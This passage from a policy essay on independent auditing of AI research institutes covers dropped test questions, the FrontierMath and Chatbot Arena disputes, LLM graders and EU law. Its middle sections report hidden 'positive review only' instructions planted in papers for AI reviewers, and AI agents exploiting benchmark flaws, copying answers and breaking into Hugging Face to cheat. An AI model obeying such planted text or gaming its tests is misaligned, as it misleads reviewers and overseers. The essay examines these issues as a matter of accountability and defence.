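The script marks every remaining answer correctly, so an auditor who checked a sample of the 950 marks would find no errors. To discover the omission, the auditor has to compare the number of questions in the test with the number of marks. A reader who knows that 50 answers are missing can work out, even without seeing them, that the institute's true score must lie between 76%, if they were all wrong, and 81%, if they were all right.

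Leaving out test questions can be legitimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, but omitted 23 that did not run reliably on the company's computers. It disclosed the omission next to the result and listed all 23 problems, so readers could calculate that the score on the full test would be between about 71% and 76%.

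Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks independently, leaves out 16 of the same problems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, some of them need network access or incompatible software, and such omissions have been fairly common among AI developers. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and expects a far smaller effect because models had solved 11 of them in earlier runs. Anthropic left out 11 problems when it tested one model, but later fixed the difficulties and used all 500.

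The firm's script differs from these cases because it removed only failures and nobody disclosed the omission. An auditor should check whether someone chose the list of omitted questions before seeing the model's answers, and whether the same list applied to every model compared.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, extremely hard mathematics problems. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. Epoch did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until then. In January 2025 a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support.

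Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions, except that it would receive only the problems for a set of 50 that was still unfinished. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, but could have told the contributors that some AI company was paying.

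Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This did not satisfy several people who replied to the post, one of whom thought a binding written promise would be worth more, since a whistleblower could later expose a breach. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development at all. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the 25% was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

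The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The gap between the two scores does not show that the December score was false, because the model and possibly the test had changed. BusinessGhana quotes Epoch's explanation that the two tests may have used different problem sets, one of 180 problems and one of 290, and an OpenAI employee's explanation that the released model was tuned for speed and everyday use.

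This was poor disclosure rather than covert manipulation. Nobody has shown that the arrangement altered a question, a mark or the model. But the mathematicians had a strong claim to be told who would see their work, and anyone reading the 25% score needed to know that OpenAI had access to the answers.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

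Every score depends partly on which visitors happen to vote, so the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, rejected much of the criticism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many as capacity allowed, and that the two identical copies differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise. It also pointed out that the study's larger gains, of 50 to 100 points, came from a simulation whose results depended on an arbitrary assumption. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking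 to nothing as new votes arrived.

LMArena is right about the noise, but a company that can choose its best result benefits from noise. If each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high at first. More votes per model would reduce this error, which probably explains much of LMArena's lower figure. LMArena is also right that picking a version people actually prefer does not distort the scores. But Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that companies could quietly discard dozens of poor results.

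Most of the researchers who wrote the study worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, so they had a stake in the matter. LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

The rules permitted the private testing, so it was not covert manipulation, but LMArena disclosed it poorly. LMArena promised to say explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues also wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time.

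### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The third dispute involves research institutes directly. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 papers awaiting peer review, with lead authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained concealed instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The text was white or tiny, so that people would miss it but software would read it. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers. The true number may be higher, because authors could have removed the instructions before making a paper public.

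One author, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a major conference, according to TechRound. KAIST said it had not known about the practice and would set rules. Another author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the instructions as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their work, which many conferences forbid.

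Lin answers that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as one that makes the AI review a different paper. The instructions in question all helped the author. This reply is convincing, although the near-identical wording of many of the instructions suggests that some authors simply copied others. Lin therefore classes the use of such instructions as a questionable research practice, without assuming bad motives.

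This is the only one of the three disputes that could be covert manipulation. The authors deliberately hid the text from editors and reviewers. Whether it had any effect depends on whether and how a reviewer used AI. Lin cites an experiment in which hidden text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own trial, hidden text made no difference when the reviewer had asked the AI for criticism. If no reviewer used AI, the instruction was only an attempt at manipulation.

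An editor can look for hidden text by comparing the words in the file with the words that software recognises in an image of each page. A similar check is useful in AI research, because a model that marks another model's answers can also mistake part of an answer for an instruction.

### Faults that nobody planted

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor and used it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, where it found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, it could get a nearly perfect score without solving any tasks. The flaws typically let the system under test reach the answers or influence the program that marked it. Repeated repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from almost 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound.

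Models find such flaws without anyone telling them to. Wang and colleagues describe one with a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench that had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the record of past changes to the software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The resulting scores may be badly wrong even though no person tampered with anything. If the same flaws exist in a training task, the reward trains the model to exploit them, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model may then do the same in other work.

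Other faults make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that o3 had often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious faults, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had helped to clean up the benchmark in 2024. All the leading models it tested could also recall details of some problems or solutions, so they had seen them in training.

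OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. An auditor who finds a wrong answer key should therefore first suspect a mistake. Faults that all favour one company or model would be more suspicious.

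### How far to trust an AI grader

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists the known weaknesses of such graders. They may prefer whichever answer comes first, and they tend to favour their own text or text similar to it.

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small AI graders with human raters and found correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Both graders were too generous and agreed more with each other than with the human raters, so using a second AI grader to confirm the first may give false reassurance.

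High agreement can hide a large error in the score. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader and human markers agreed on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. In another 10.8% of answers, the grader rejected what the human markers accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted what they rejected. As a result, the grader gave the model a score of 62.1%, while the human markers would have given it 72.0%. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately.

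The sample also has to include answers written by AI, because those are the ones a benchmark has to mark. *BenGER* (2026) tested an AI grader on German law problems. Measured against one expert, the grader was good enough to replace a human reviewer for answers that people had written, but not for answers that AI had written. The marking scale matters too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, overall, AI and human graders agreed best on a scale from 0 to 5.

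These choices let a dishonest developer pick whichever grader or scale produces the best score. But a developer may also have good reasons to change the grader. For example, OpenAI replaced the standard grader on one test because that grader often made mistakes, and disclosed this beside the scores.

### The checks

No single check covers all these faults.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
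|---|---|---|
| Marking the saved answers again with independent code | Dropped questions, altered marks, arithmetic errors | Leaked questions, wrong answer keys |
| Testing the model on secret questions | Training on the test, or repeated tuning to it | Small differences, mistakes in the secret questions |
| Comparing the grader with human markers | A biased or careless grader | Dropped questions |
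| Logging every omitted question and every attempt | Selective reporting | Attempts that nobody logged |
| Disclosing who paid for the test and who saw it first | Conflicts of interest | Whether anyone took advantage of them |

Someone who has not seen the firm's script should write the independent code, since a programmer who copies the script's rules may also copy the fault. The auditor then compares the two results question by question. For the institute's model, this would give exactly 76% and a list of the 50 missing questions, probably within a day. It would also give a mark to answers that the script could not read, so a person should check those.

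Secret questions are less precise because the model may find them slightly easier or harder by chance. With 50 questions, a model that scores 25% could have a true score anywhere from about 13% to 37%. FrontierMath's planned set of 50 could therefore have shown whether o3 was far better than models that scored 2%, but not whether 25% was a few points too high. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing the institute's 76% from the claimed 80%, an auditor would need about 800 new questions of the same difficulty.

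Keeping the questions secret also means that few people can check them, which may be one reason why so many errors survived in FrontierMath. An institute could let a few outside experts review the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and replace any question once a developer has seen it.

To compare the grader with human markers, the auditor should draw a random sample of the model's own answers and have at least two people mark each one without seeing the grader's mark. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats the agreement between people as the practical limit for a grader on subjective questions. It also compares the grader's marks with human marks separately for each family of models, which can reveal favouritism that an overall average hides. An auditor who suspects a grader of favouring one company can test this by submitting the same answers with only the company's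 name changed. Software can repeat the test thousands of times, so even a small bias should show up.

The log should record every version of the model that took the test and every omitted question, with the reason for the omission, who decided on it and the date. Epoch publishes a dated list of changes to its SWE-bench test, including changes it expects to make no difference. Someone could try to hide a poor result by leaving it out of the log, but the run would usually still appear in the records of computing time, which the auditor can compare with the log.

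Disclosure takes the least effort and requires no access to the model. Epoch AI now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI also publishes a list of its funders with dates, amounts and purposes. The institute in the example could have disclosed in one sentence that the firm that supplied its preference data also wrote its scoring script. Readers would then have had a reason to ask for the script before relying on the 80% figure.

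## The case for independent audit, and the objections

With the right records, an outside auditor could find both changes in the institute example: the 250 altered preference records and the script that drops 50 wrong answers. Whether research institutes should have to let an auditor in is a separate question, since an audit costs money, exposes confidential material and can miss what it is looking for. The argument for requiring audits runs as follows:

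1. Outsiders supply much of what shapes a model's training and scores.
2. A small contribution can change the result.
3. The institute's own tests may miss the change, or the institute may not want to find it.
4. Staff often cannot see what a supplier did, so they cannot report it.
5. An outsider with access can find some of what the institute misses.
6. The benefit of the audit exceeds its cost.

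Someone could accept everything except the claim about cost and still oppose a legal duty, because many useful checks are too expensive to require.

### Suppliers and small changes

Outsiders supply a lot, but they may not be the main danger. ByteDance accused its own intern, and xAI said someone had bypassed its review process. An audit of suppliers' files alone would have missed both. The auditor should therefore follow each contribution from delivery to the training run, which also exposes changes the institute's staff made on the way. This would still not catch a change that a developer makes while the model is running, like Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5. Forethought thinks third-party verification should probably replace companies' promises not to make such changes.

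The claim that small contributions can alter results is much stronger for scoring than for training. The effect of dropping 50 wrong answers from a test can be calculated exactly, while an institute could reasonably doubt that 250 altered preference records would change its model's advice. An institute that can run only one check should therefore have someone recalculate its scores.

### Why the institute's own checks may fail

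One objection to independent audit is that an institute's engineers know its model better than any visitor and want it to work. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, accepts this point in its 2026 proposal for outside assessment of training runs. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises Apollo's answer that a developer's engineers have the advantage with faults they are already investigating, but that the developer has the least reason to examine the cases that most need an outsider. The newsletter also quotes Anthropic's admission that its own screening of training tasks "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it".

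Wanting a product to succeed can also make people overlook its faults. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from management. False test scores rarely cause deaths, but the group leader in the institute example also had authority over the check and an interest in its result.

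An institute could deal with some of its blind spots without an auditor by requiring the annotation firm to hand over the annotators' original choices, so that its own staff can compare them with the delivered file. This is the cheapest remedy, and every institute that buys preference data should write it into the contract. But a small institute has no such bargaining power over the publisher of a base model, and records are useless if nobody compares them. A supplier with many customers might also prefer to open its files to one auditor rather than to each customer. That auditor could notice the same fault in deliveries to several customers, who would each see only their own.

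### What a clean report is worth

A clean audit report can do harm if readers treat it as a guarantee. Financial auditors have long had this problem, since many readers believe that an audit rules out fraud when the auditor has promised much less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

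Brundage and colleagues would have every report state one of four levels of assurance:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
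| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new methods of evasion |

The two lowest levels of audit are poorly suited to detecting covert manipulation, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says at the first level and assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone at the second. The two highest levels did not yet exist when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026. The group thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began at once.

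However, the levels describe a company that might deceive its own auditor. If a supplier has deceived the institute, the institute has good reason to help the auditor, and a fairly simple audit could succeed. But the group leader knew about both changes, so the auditor should get the files from the institute's computing department and report to the director or the governing board.

A narrow report also leaves less room for false reassurance. An auditor can support the statement that the delivered file differs from the annotators' choices in 250 of 1,000,000 records, and add that nobody checked the base model, but no auditor can support the claim that the model is free of manipulation. The finding should lapse when the institute trains the model on another batch.

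### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. Few research institutes could pay that. A general duty to commission such audits would push small groups out of publishing models and leave that to large companies. Brundage and colleagues also think only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI, so a sudden duty would probably produce many hasty audits. IAPS confines its security proposals to the most advanced systems, partly to spare smaller research projects the expense.

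These prices are for examining a large company and its closed models. Checking one dataset and one script is a much smaller job. Suppose, as an invented example, that it takes an outside engineer five days at €1,000 a day, and that the false score would otherwise bring the institute a €200,000 grant payment it is not entitled to. If the audit always catches manipulation, it saves more than its €5,000 cost on average when the chance of manipulation is above 2.5%, or one in 40.

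Nobody knows how common manipulation is. In the earlier invented example about mistaken accusations, manipulation caused one in every 100 strange scores. Auditing every strange score would save an average of €2,000 for each €5,000 spent. Once two experts had independently judged a score suspicious, the chance of manipulation rose to about 77%, and an audit would save about €154,000 on average. So the financial case is strong for auditing after a credible report but weak for auditing everyone.

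This calculation leaves out two benefits. An audit also finds honest mistakes, which were common in the benchmarks that researchers checked in 2026, and it protects people who would have relied on the false score. Both are reasons for cheap routine checks, but they do not justify spending $300,000 to audit an institute whose model has a few dozen users.

### Secrets, personal data and security

Suppliers often refuse inspection, arguing that their methods are trade secrets. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that US courts have even denied criminal defendants access to the code of software that produced evidence against them. Katyal sees whistleblower protection as one way to counter such secrecy.

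This objection is weak in the institute example because the firm has already delivered the questions, the answers and what it says were the annotators' choices. The original choices would reveal almost nothing more unless somebody had changed them. The auditor does not need the firm's prices or the software it uses to recruit annotators.

The objection is stronger when a developer's unreleased weights and an evaluator's secret questions must be on the same computer. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit behind the four levels of assurance, tested a way to do this with Google. After both sides had approved the program, Google's weights and AVERI's questions were encrypted and sent to a sealed-off part of a Google computer. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. According to MINT Research, the encryption added less than 5% to the computing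 cost, and most of the expense was for legal agreements and code review. However, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and it had to rely on Google's own services to confirm that the sealed-off part was genuine. The partners published no score, so the trial shows only that such a test is possible.

Personal data needs simpler precautions. An auditor can compare two sets of choices using codes instead of annotators' names, and any private details in the questions can stay on the institute's computers.

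Every additional person with access could leak or alter files. The institute can reduce this risk by giving the auditor a read-only copy on a monitored machine. Auditors do not need the model's weights to check labels or recalculate a score. The security risk is serious when an auditor needs the weights of a powerful unreleased model, but few research institutes have one.

### Academic freedom

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint. The power to order an audit could threaten that freedom, even if a routine check such as counting test questions hardly does. A ministry that disliked an institute's criticism of a government chatbot might demand repeated audits. Researchers might also avoid unusual data or controversial subjects if they expected to defend every choice to an inspector.

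These objections are good reasons to limit what auditors may examine and who may send them. An auditor can check whether a file is the one the supplier delivered and whether a published score includes every question, without judging whether the research was worth doing. The audit duty could begin only when an institute releases a model or gives a score to someone who will rely on it, which would exempt laboratory experiments. A body independent of the government should decide which institutes to audit. Researchers who plant hidden behaviour to study it, as Lamerton and Roger did, could register the experiment beforehand so that an auditor does not mistake it for sabotage.

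Funders already audit how researchers spend grants without telling them what to conclude. Academic freedom protects an institute's choice of questions and methods, but gives it little support for hiding 50 wrong answers.

### Auditors paid by those they audit

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to please the client. The best evidence comes from pollution audits rather than AI audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. They report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

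3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, describes a trial of the reform in which 233 of 473 plants received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Other agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and their plants then cut pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show which mattered most. It also relied on measurements that a second inspector could repeat, which is possible for a model's test score but not for a judgement about its hidden motives.

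The collapse of the US energy company Enron is a warning about conflicts of interest in auditing. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit could have cost it both fees. A firm that sells data or scoring scripts to an AI research institute and then offers to audit them would have a similar conflict.

Full independence is difficult in such a small field. The Decoder reported that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. AVERI refuses money from the companies and their executives but accepts free use of several companies' models, including Google DeepMind's. It took no payment for the trial with Google. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The Gujarat results support that rule, and a research funder could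 easily apply it by keeping back a small part of each grant to pay an auditor the funder chooses.

### What EU law already requires

EU law has several rules on documenting or testing AI models, but most were not written with research institutes in mind.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach a research institute? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53: training summary | Providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the training content | Yes, if the institute is a provider, even of an open-source model |
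| AI Act, Article 53: documentation | Providers record where their data came from, how they selected it and how they tested the model | Only if the institute is a provider and the open-source exemption does not apply |
| Code of Practice: outside evaluation | Signatories have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk | Almost never |
| AI Act, Article 92: official evaluation | The AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model | Possibly, if the institute is a provider |
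| Medical device law | An approved outside body checks higher-risk devices before sale | Only if the institute makes such a device |
| Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines pay for a yearly independent audit | No |

The provider writes both the summary and the documentation, and nobody has to compare them with the data, so they are not audits. They still help an auditor, because a developer who has documented the origin of its data has already done part of the inventory.

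The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring an independent examination, but it is voluntary. Signatories may also go without outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and find none, or if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe. This commitment covers only models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The larger of the first two Apertus models is among the largest that public institutions in Europe have trained, but training its 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

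Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider is complying with the Act. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. But it can use these powers only against providers. If an institute publishes an open-source model and has to produce only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, the Office would have little reason to examine the model's preference data. The annotation firm is not a provider, so the Office would have to seek its records through the institute.

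None of these rules requires a typical institute to let an independent person check whether a supplier's labels are genuine or whether a published score is complete.

### Designs for an audit

The audit of company accounts is the most developed model. EU law requires audits of medium-sized and large companies, listed companies, banks and insurers, but lets member states exempt other small companies. Shareholders formally appoint the auditor, because the audit examines the managers' own figures. Listed companies, banks and insurers must normally change auditors after ten years, and EU law caps what their auditors may earn from them for other services. The table compares this system with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues and with a possible version for research institutes.

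| Question | Company accounts in the EU | Brundage and colleagues | A version for institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor? | The shareholders | The company for now, on standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor | The funder or the governing board |
| What access does the auditor get? | The accounting records, with explanations from managers | Queries and some documents at the lowest level; training data, internal records and interviews at higher ones | Delivered files, original labels, scripts, saved answers and logs |
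| What becomes public? | The auditor's opinion, with the accounts | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair | The findings, what the auditor did not check, and who paid |
| What triggers an audit? | The end of the financial year | A yearly or half-yearly review, plus major releases, training runs and incidents | A release or funding claim, random selection, or a credible report |

Apollo Research's proposal covers access in more detail. According to MINT Research, outsiders would first test versions of the model saved during training. With deeper access, they would examine the training data and reward models, and then how the developer responded to each warning sign. They would find the altered preference records only if they had access to the data. The investigation at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face shows why the terms matter. The agreed scope excluded how the agents'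 behaviour had arisen during training, so the investigators could not pursue the question an audit of outside contributions would start with.

In the United States, audits are spreading among the largest companies. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission yearly independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Neither the law nor the promise would cover the institute in the example.

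### A lighter duty for small institutes

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose thresholds that fit the purpose of a rule and to revise them when the technology changes. For research institutes, computing power is a poor basis for the threshold, because a small model that advises doctors can do more damage than a large one that nobody uses. The duty to undergo an audit could depend instead on who relies on the model.

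| Who relies on the model or score | What the institute does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly other researchers | Keeps the original labels, script, saved answers and a list of omitted questions; names its suppliers | A researcher from another institute recalculates the main score |
| A funder paying on the basis of the score, or thousands of users | The same, and opens its records on request | An auditor chosen by the funder, for a random sample of projects |
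| Patients, or others who could suffer serious harm | The same, and saves the model before and after each stage of training | An independent team, before release and after major changes |

The recalculation in the first row might take a day, and institutes could do it for each other. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors because many already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. In a narrow field, the only available expert may be a rival or a former student, so both institutes should declare such ties.

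Random selection keeps the cost of the middle row low. If a funder supports 200 projects and audits ten a year at €5,000 each, it spends €50,000, or €250 per project. An institute that cheated every year for five years would have a 23% chance of at least one audit. Repayment alone would be a weak deterrent, since a 5% chance of returning €200,000 costs a cheat €10,000 on average. The funder would also need to exclude dishonest institutes from later grants.

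### How a whistleblower's report could start an audit

The Whistleblower Directive already requires an institute to follow up a report diligently. It does not mention audits, but a reporting office that cannot read a scoring script could hardly follow up the researcher's report properly without someone who can. It could proceed as follows:

1. The office secures the evidence before it tells the group leader anything.
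2. An outside expert spends a day on the cheapest test, recalculating the score and comparing a few of the records named in the report.
3. If the result supports the report, the office commissions a full audit from someone with no ties to the group or the firm.
4. The auditor receives technical questions to answer, without the report or the name of the person who made it.

The one-day test protects the group from a rival who files false reports to burden it with audits. If the test shows that the script merely skips answers it cannot read, the institute can correct the score and may not need to accuse anyone.

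Routine audits could also conceal that someone had made a report. If auditors visit only after complaints, a six-person group will know from a visit that one of its members has complained. The group cannot be sure of this when some visits are random.

The same report could go to the AI Office if the institute is a provider. The Office could ask for documents and, if these did not settle the matter, use its power under Article 92. It does not have to, and a whistleblower cannot force it to. A funder could offer a more dependable route by stating in its grant agreements that a credible report leads to an audit the institute may not refuse.

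Auditors also need a way to report. An auditor who finds the altered records does so through work, so the Directive can protect the auditor if the alteration is a covered breach. EU law also requires auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers who suspect fraud to tell the company and, if it does not investigate, the authorities. A contract for auditing AI training data could include the same duty, so that a director who preferred to keep the 80% could not just ignore the report.
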